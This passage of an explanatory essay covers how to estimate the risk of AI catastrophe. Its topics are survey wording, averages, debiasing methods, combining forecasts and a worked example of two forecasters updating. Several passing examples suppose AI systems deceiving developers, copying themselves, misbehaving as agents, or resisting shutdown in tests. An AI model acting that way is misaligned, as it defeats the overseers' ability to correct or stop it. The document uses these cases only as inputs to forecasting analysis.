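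One of the eleven arguments was a control, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the least effective at raising estimates. The argument from expert opinion, that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction, was the least effective of all. A reader of the results suggested that people had simply moved towards 5%. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, even though campaigners often quote the 5% to alarm people.

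AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and didn't check it carefully for errors. The researchers also compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Still, it would be rash to conclude much from a change of a point or two after someone hears a warning, because so many people also moved the other way.

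### How wording affects AI researchers' answers

Some changes in wording should change the answer because they change the event being estimated. When Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to assume that organisations and governments would take practical steps to reduce AI risks, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm fell from 18 to 5. The lower estimates are not a sign of inconsistency, because the assumption changed the question.

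In its large 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

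Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked the general question. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. The same gap between medians appeared in 2022. Perhaps extinction seemed more likely when the question gave people a specific story to imagine.

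A fourth question asked respondents to assume that machines would one day match humans at every task, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, the last of which included outcomes such as human extinction. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The answers should have been higher, because this category is at least as broad as extinction and the question took the arrival of powerful AI for granted. Seeing the good outcomes on the same page may have reminded people to assign them some of the probability.

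Critics' more basic objection, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that framing a question around extinction promotes that answer. AI Impacts points out that its invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and that the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little about the subject. This is good evidence that the median didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to take part. It is weaker evidence that the wording had no effect, because a question that mentions extinction might most influence someone who has never considered it.

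Open questions avoid suggesting an answer. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that over 4,000 researchers answered "What worries you most about AI?", and concludes that existential threats were not their main concern. This doesn't contradict the 5% estimate, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and still think extinction has a one in twenty chance.

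The form of the question also seems to affect the public's answers. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. When YouGov offered people a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it, or may fear that writing it down would look silly. A list can therefore prompt new concern as well as reveal concern that an open question misses.

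AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models in November 2026 and still used the 2023 answers for comparison. Wording remains a problem when the respondents are AI models, because a single question can't show whether they would have given the same probability if they had filled in "1 in X".

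### What "the average person" says

How researchers summarise the answers can change the result as much as the question does. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Both figures accurately summarise the same answers, and the table uses invented groups of ten people to show how they can differ.

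| Ten answers | Mode (most common) | Median (middle) | Mean (total ÷ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 1% | 15% | 27% |
| The same, except that the three lowest answers are 0.001% | 0.001% | 15% | 26.7% |
| Everyone answers 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The median of ten answers is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so a newspaper could report that the average person in the first group puts the risk at 15% even though nobody in the group gave that answer. Four of them put it at 2% or less, and three put it at 50% or more. Those three contribute 210 of the 270 points in the total, which raises the mean to 27%. In the last group, the same report would be accurate for everyone.

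The second row is relevant to the dispute about tiny probabilities. If everyone who answered 1% had meant one in 100,000, the median wouldn't change and the mean would hardly move. Confusion about small numbers among the least worried people therefore can't explain a median of 15%. The median would fall only if people near the middle also meant something smaller than they answered.

A person who answers 1% can seem dismissive beside a median of 15%, even if 1% is the most common answer in the survey. Medians also vary between surveys that all use percentages. The median was 2% among the institute's college graduates, 11% in the AI Impacts survey and 15% in the Rethink Priorities survey. Different samples and definitions may explain much of this variation, but people who want to show that the public is calm or frightened can still choose a figure that supports their view.

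### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Like Gold, they think such a number makes a personal judgment look like a measurement, since there are no similar past cases and no well-tested theory to base it on. The "1 in X" result could support the even more sceptical view that many people have no probability in mind until somebody asks for one.

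That is probably true of the exact figures, but the answers weren't pure noise. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes (2% against 5%). When they answered in odds, it was 50% (1 in 30 million against 1 in 15 million). The ratio barely changed, while both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million. One pair of medians is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may have beliefs about which risks are larger without having any about how large they are.

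Refusing to give numbers also doesn't remove the judgments behind them. AI Impacts argues that a government that rushes or regulates a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that officials can discuss reasons without inventing a probability, and choose safeguards that make sense across a wide range of risks. This works for cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents, but less well for expensive ones, such as halting the development of more powerful models. A halt might be worthwhile if the risk is 10% and wasteful if it is 1 in 30 million, so whoever decides has to believe something about where in that range the risk lies.

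Stating a probability in words instead of numbers can contribute to serious mistakes. In 1961, American military planners told President Kennedy that the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general responsible for the phrase, had meant odds of about three to one against. The invasion failed, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that Gray believed his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder.

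*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people that compared probabilities given in words, in numbers and in both. Numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement about what the sender meant and made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones. The experiment tested whether people understood an estimate, not whether the estimate was sound, so an unfounded number would also have been understood clearly.

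The sceptical argument applies to low figures as much as to high ones. People use a double standard if they call a 5% chance of extinction meaningless because nobody can measure it, but are reassured by a 1 in 30 million chance. They also use one if they quote the 5% as what experts believe, but reject the lower figure as a result of how the question was asked.

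## How forecasters can correct for both kinds of bias

Forecasters can gauge how firm an estimate is by writing it both as a percentage and as "1 in X", but this does not show whether a wish to feel reassured or alarmed has affected it. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce such bias, mostly on questions whose answers were known within a year. Nobody can yet check whether the same methods improve forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100.

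### Considering the opposite

Considering how the opposite of a belief might be true can reduce bias more than trying to be fair, which is what most people do when they want to correct for bias. In two experiments in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider how the opposite of what they believed might be true. Those who considered the opposite were less biased in both experiments, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and the other on how they check their impressions of someone's personality.

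A forecaster can apply this to AI by imagining that a study had used the same method and found the opposite. Someone who rejects a survey of AI researchers because few of them replied should ask whether they would have mentioned the response rate if the median estimate had been 0.1%. Someone who shares a report of a model deceiving its testers should ask whether they would have trusted the same test if the model had been honest.

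The exercise can help forecasters apply their standards more evenly, but it can't supply missing evidence. A forecaster might also imagine a weak version of the opposing case, refute it, and become more confident. An honest check need not always move an estimate towards the middle.

### Training and reference classes

Short lessons in probability have improved real forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a team that included Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, competed in forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. The training taught them to start from past cases, update in proportion to the evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Their Brier scores were 10% better than those of untrained volunteers in the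 first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three.

In the fourth year, trained volunteers recorded which lessons they had used in each forecast. Forecasts that used comparisons with past cases tended to be more accurate, but those that used lessons about political science did not. Volunteers chose which lessons to use, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the greater accuracy.

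The training told forecasters to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of the case, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. For AI, it makes sense to include at least one class that an opponent would choose, and to write down the probability each class suggests before deciding how much weight it deserves. Suppose a forecaster thinks that "new technologies" suggests a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and "encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one" suggests 30%. The estimate is then a weighted average:

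estimate = weight on encounters × 30% + weight on technologies × 0.1%

A weight of 2% on encounters gives an estimate of about 0.7%, and a weight of 65% gives about 20%. Two people who calculate their estimates this way will at least discover that they disagree about the weight. But what people want to be true can bias their choice of weight as easily as their final estimate, and no record of past catastrophes can show which weight is right.

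Even the 0.1% depends on which cases the forecaster counts. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has never happened by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first by the second. If none of 50 major technologies has caused a catastrophe, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 52, or 1.9%. If the forecaster instead counts 1,000 smaller inventions, none of which has caused a catastrophe, the chance is about 0.1%.

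### Splitting a risk into steps

A forecaster can also break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* lists the method among promising ways to improve probability judgments, but it can badly bias estimates about AI.

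Forecasts built from many steps can come out too low, partly because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 98% chance, the whole sequence has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). A cautious forecaster who writes 90% for each will get only 35%. Adding more steps lowers the answer further, even if they just describe the same events in finer detail. Forecasters also underestimate the total if they forget other routes to the same outcome, or if they estimate a late step as though the earlier ones hadn't happened. For example, an AI system that has already deceived its developers and copied itself is more likely to resist shutdown than a typical system.

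The same method can exaggerate a risk when a forecaster splits up safety instead. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and gives each a 50% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 1.6% (0.5⁶). If the forecaster also lists six things that must all go right for people to stay safe and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% (0.8⁶) and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. None of the twelve numbers looks extreme, so anyone who splits the risk should do it both ways and treat a large gap between the answers as a sign that some steps are wrong or missing.

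### Checking a record for drift

A forecaster's own past estimates can reveal a bias that no single estimate would. Someone who puts the risk at 10% today but expects to put it at 15% next year, whatever happens, should move to 15% now. The averaging rule for cruxes applies here too, so a rational forecaster will change their mind, but the changes they expect should average out to zero when weighted by probability.

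A forecaster can check for drift by writing down every change to an estimate, with the date and the reason, and seeing whether the changes average about zero. Someone who has raised their estimate after every new model release for three years probably should have expected some of that progress from the start. Likewise, someone who has lowered it a little after every release that did no serious harm probably should have expected some of those releases to be harmless.

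Counting the rises and falls in a forecast can mislead, especially for rare events. Suppose a forecaster at 2% sees a 95% chance of a quiet year, which would lower the estimate to 1.8%, and a 5% chance of alarming news, which would raise it to 5.8%. The average is still 2% (0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 5.8%). Even without any bias, this forecaster will probably lower the estimate several years in a row.

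*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers another test, based on how much a person's probability estimates move. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the current estimate. On average, a rational person's total movement equals the fall in their uncertainty. Suppose someone is estimating the chance that two coins will both land heads. They start at 25%, so their uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and it falls to zero once they know the result. If the first coin lands tails, their estimate drops to 0%, for a total movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, their estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875.

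When Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 world events, the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much in one half of the year tended to have the same problem in the other half. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), suggests one reason. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. News about AI arrives almost daily, and most of it is weak evidence about extinction.

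These checks will miss some biased forecasters. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a simple test for drift usually missed common biases such as overreacting to news, although they expect it to do better with someone who always moves in the same direction. They also describe a version that could detect motivated beliefs, but the researcher would have to know which belief the person was motivated to reach. And no statistical test can show that someone is biased from a single record of very small changes. A person who has put the risk of AI catastrophe at about 0.1%, or about 90%, for ten years may be stubborn or may have seen no evidence that justified a bigger change.

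### Paying for accuracy

People who run forecasting tournaments can also give participants a reason to want the right answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. They told another group that nobody would score its forecasts and that five people would win $100 by lottery.

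The scored group's median accuracy was about 0.19 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, and its typical member spent 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37. A separate group of 17 superforecasters, who also competed for prizes, was even more accurate and typically spent over two hours. Effort and experience may therefore matter more than a modest prize.

A prize can't work in the usual way for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. It could even encourage dishonesty if it went only to the most accurate forecaster. Someone who believes the risk is 1% would, by their own estimate, have a 99% chance of beating honest rivals by answering 0%.

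The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses an average of 0.00008 points. A forecaster who says 40% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Logarithmic scoring penalizes forecasters more heavily for nearly ruling out something that then happens. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave, which is 4.6 for 1% and 6.9 for 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. However, forecasters receive this penalty only if the event happens.

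### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers reward forecasters before the outcome is known. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them at random into two teams that don't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, their best prediction of its median is their own best guess at the truth.

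In the same experiment, Karger and colleagues told a third group that they would win by making forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, this group was as accurate as the group that competed on Brier scores, and more accurate than the unscored group. It did slightly worse than the Brier group on a measure that covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible.

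The method can fail if forecasters expect others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win only if they all agree. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, but they would also win if they all answered zero. The researchers show that one forecaster known to work hard can remove this temptation, because the others then have to work hard to match that person's answer.

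Forecasters may also hold back information they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

Expected bias is a more serious problem for AI. If organisers put worried people on one team and sceptics on the other, a worried forecaster who believes 20% but knows the sceptics will say 0.12% should answer 0.12% to win. That would test how well the camps know each other without revealing anything about the risk. Mixing the camps at random would help, but a fear or hope that nearly everyone shared would still bias both teams, and they would still win by agreeing.

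In a 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that participants get feedback within days. They treat the results as a "silver standard" that deserves trust only if it proves useful in other ways, such as predicting events that researchers can check.

### Stating the other side's case and choosing questions in advance

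Before two people argue about a forecast, each can write out the other's case and revise it until the other accepts it as fair. They can then identify the exact claim they disagree on. This should resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding. It may not resolve many others, since the two camps in the adversarial collaboration could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed widely at the end.

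The forecasters can also agree on cruxes and write down how much each answer would change their estimates. The cruxes should be strongly linked to the catastrophe but overlap little with each other, because five questions about the same ability amount to one question. Karger and colleagues (2022) recommend choosing early warning signs by the same two standards. The forecasters should also say who will decide the answers and what would count as a failed test, so that neither can make excuses later. Some dangers might arrive without any warning sign, and cruxes would not help with those.

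Some questions aren't worth answering even if the answers would change an estimate. The value of information is how much better a person expects their decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company release an AI system. Delaying the release until engineers have made the system safe would cost $10 billion, and releasing a dangerous system would cost $200 billion. The government should delay if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the system is dangerous (10 ÷ 200).

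An available test flags 80% of dangerous systems but also 10% of safe ones. Its value depends on what the government believed beforehand.

| Chance of danger before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm | Effect on the decision | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | Releases either way | $0 |
| 4% | 25% | 0.9% | Delays only after an alarm | $5.1 billion |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | Delays either way | $0 |

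For the government that puts the chance of a dangerous system at 4%, releasing without a test has an expected cost of $8 billion (4% of $200 billion). With the test, it pays for a delay 12.8% of the time and misses a dangerous system 0.8% of the time, for a combined expected cost of $2.9 billion. The test is therefore worth about $5.1 billion.

The test could change the estimates of the governments at 0.1% and 30%, but not their decisions, so it is worth nothing to them. Each would need a different improvement. If the test gave false alarms for only 1% of safe systems, an alarm would raise the first government's estimate from 0.1% to 7% and lead it to delay. If the test caught 95% of dangerous systems, the absence of an alarm would lower the second government's estimate from 30% to 2% and lead it to release. People who disagree about whether a safety test is "good" may each be right about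 what they need from it.

### Why averaging is not neutral

An outsider who can't decide between two camps might simply average their forecasts. The medians in the adversarial collaboration were 20% and 0.12%, and their ordinary average is about 10%. Forecasting researchers often use the geometric mean of the odds instead. They convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the two odds, take the square root, and convert back:

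- 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012
- √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173
- 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The answers differ by a factor of six, although both methods give the camps equal weight. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that very low forecasts have much more influence on the geometric mean than on the ordinary average. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%. That is a serious weakness if a question's format can change people's smallest probabilities by a large factor. The ordinary average has the reverse problem of depending almost entirely on the worried camp. It would double if that camp said 40% instead of 20%, however low the sceptics' forecast was.

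*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that different methods of combining forecasts are correct in different circumstances. The ordinary average is correct when one of two experts or models is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is correct when, for example, both forecasts repeat the same evidence. If two people start from the same prior and see independent evidence, neither is correct, and the right method is to multiply their odds and correct for the prior.

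The two AI camps have seen much of the same evidence, which might favour the geometric mean, but they also disagree about which picture of the world is correct, which favours the ordinary average. If an outsider gives each camp's picture a 50% chance of being right, 10% is the better answer. If the outsider gives the worried camp's picture only a 25% chance, the answer is about 5%.

The geometric method's record doesn't settle the matter. The Good Judgment Project used a version that beat a simple average by as much as 60%, but that version also gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, and it could push the combined forecast further from 50%, on the theory that a group knows more than its average member. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that a small push is more likely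 to help than to harm when forecasters have different information. A moderate push (raising the odds to the power of 1.5) would turn the two camps' combined forecast of 1.7% into 0.2%.

Someone who tries several methods of combining forecasts and reports the one they like can still reach a preferred conclusion. It is better to choose the method before seeing the forecasts, and to publish the separate forecasts beside the 10% average, since neither camp believes that figure.

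### Keeping the forecast separate from the decision

A missed disaster can do far more harm than a false alarm. Like dread, that difference should affect how people act on a forecast, not the forecast itself. A dispute between the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and Tetlock helps show why.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticised forecasters who predicted a single number of COVID-19 deaths. Pandemic deaths are "fat-tailed", meaning a few enormous events account for most of the total, so the average of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the next one. They argued that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for precaution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane while it is still possible. They limited this argument to dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system. They also called using forecasting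 tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* in 2022 that the tournaments were never meant for that. Most of the questions concerned events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. But the three researchers thought better forecasts could still help people decide when to sound an alarm. They illustrated this with hypothetical forecasters of realistic skill, whose false alarm rates appear in the table below. The last two columns add an invented example in which superforecasters assess 100 possible threats, one of which is real, and missing it counts as a loss of 500.

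| Real threats caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | Expected cost if a false alarm costs 1 | Expected cost if a false alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 266 | 408 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 130 | 575 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 94 | 896 |

If false alarms do little harm, the best threshold for sounding the alarm catches 99% of threats, even though it also flags 90% of harmless cases. If false alarms do ten times as much harm, the best threshold catches only half of the threats. The forecasters' estimates are the same in both cases, and only the threshold changes. Tetlock and colleagues would have analysts make the forecasts and policymakers choose the threshold.

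Tetlock and colleagues also argued that nobody can do without probabilities. If a worst-case story were enough to justify precaution, anyone with such a story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider. When Taleb and colleagues call some warnings frivolous, they are already judging how likely the harms are. But Tetlock and colleagues conceded that their own methods would probably help less as events became rarer, and that nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the methods stopped helping.

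*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) rejected the proposed reconciliation. Its main point was that the probability of passing a threshold can be a very poor guide to the expected damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people. The expected toll is about 10,000 if such pandemics kill just over a million, but 500,000 if they kill 50 million on average. A forecaster could be excellent at estimating the 1% without knowing which of these tolls to expect.

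This is a strong objection to relying on forecasts of a "major harm event", which could kill 50 people or billions. It is weaker for forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, because the death toll can be at most ten times the threshold. But extinction would also prevent all future lives, so it could be far more than ten times as bad as a catastrophe that just meets the threshold.

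People can accept Taleb and colleagues' argument without raising their probability of catastrophe. If a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe and costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth buying at any risk above 0.1%. A sceptic at 0.12% and a worried person at 20% should both support it. If it costs a twentieth as much, the risk has to be above 5%, and they will disagree. The sceptic can support the cheaper safeguard without pretending to believe in a 20% risk, and the worried person can admit that a 20% risk doesn't justify every proposal.

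### A worked case

Suppose two forecasters, Iris and Omar, want to reconsider their estimates at the end of 2026. They agree to estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. Both use the two reference classes described earlier. Iris gives "encounters with a more capable group" a weight of 2% and starts with an estimate of 0.7%, while Omar gives it a weight of 65% and starts with 20%.

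They then look at the same evidence. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and there are published reports of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving. Suppose the reports also show that monitoring stopped most of these incidents before they did serious harm. The forecasters write down a likelihood ratio for each item.

Iris had expected slow progress. She decides that progress this fast had a 40% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, so her ratio is 2. Omar had expected fast progress either way. He puts the chances at 85% and 80%, so his ratio is about 1.06. His forecast already accounted for most of this news, so he shouldn't treat it as proof that he was right.

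For the incidents, they agree on 90% and 75%, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio is low because agents used by millions of people would probably misbehave sometimes even in a safe world. They check this by considering the opposite. If there had been no incidents, the ratio would have been 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4, so both should have become considerably less worried. Iris can't call the incidents meaningless if she would have cited their absence as good news.

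They also agree that effective monitoring is somewhat less likely if a catastrophe is coming, and give it a ratio of 0.8.

| | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.7% | 20% |
| After fast progress | 1.4% | 21% |
| After the incidents | 1.7% | 24% |
| After the evidence on monitoring | 1.3% | 20% |

Iris has nearly doubled her estimate and Omar has ended where he started, though they treated the evidence about incidents the same way. If Omar had counted ten similar incidents as independent evidence, he would have multiplied his odds by about six (1.2¹⁰) and raised his estimate from 21% to 62%. But the incidents have common causes, such as the growing number of agents, so together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent incidents would be.

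Before they finish, they register a crux. By the end of 2028, will an independent laboratory that both of them trust find that a leading AI agent resists shutdown in more than 1% of runs on a fixed set of tests, when nobody has instructed it to? Iris thinks a "yes" has a 50% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Omar says 80% and 40%. These numbers commit them to their future estimates:

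| | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 1.3% | 20% |
| If the answer is yes | 6% | 33% |
| If the answer is no | 0.7% | 8% |

Suppose Omar and Iris are also considering a safeguard that costs a twentieth as much as the catastrophe it would prevent, so it is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Omar supports it now and would still support it after a "no". Iris opposes it now but would support it after a "yes", so the test is more useful to her. Omar would need to propose another question to get evidence that could change his mind about the safeguard.
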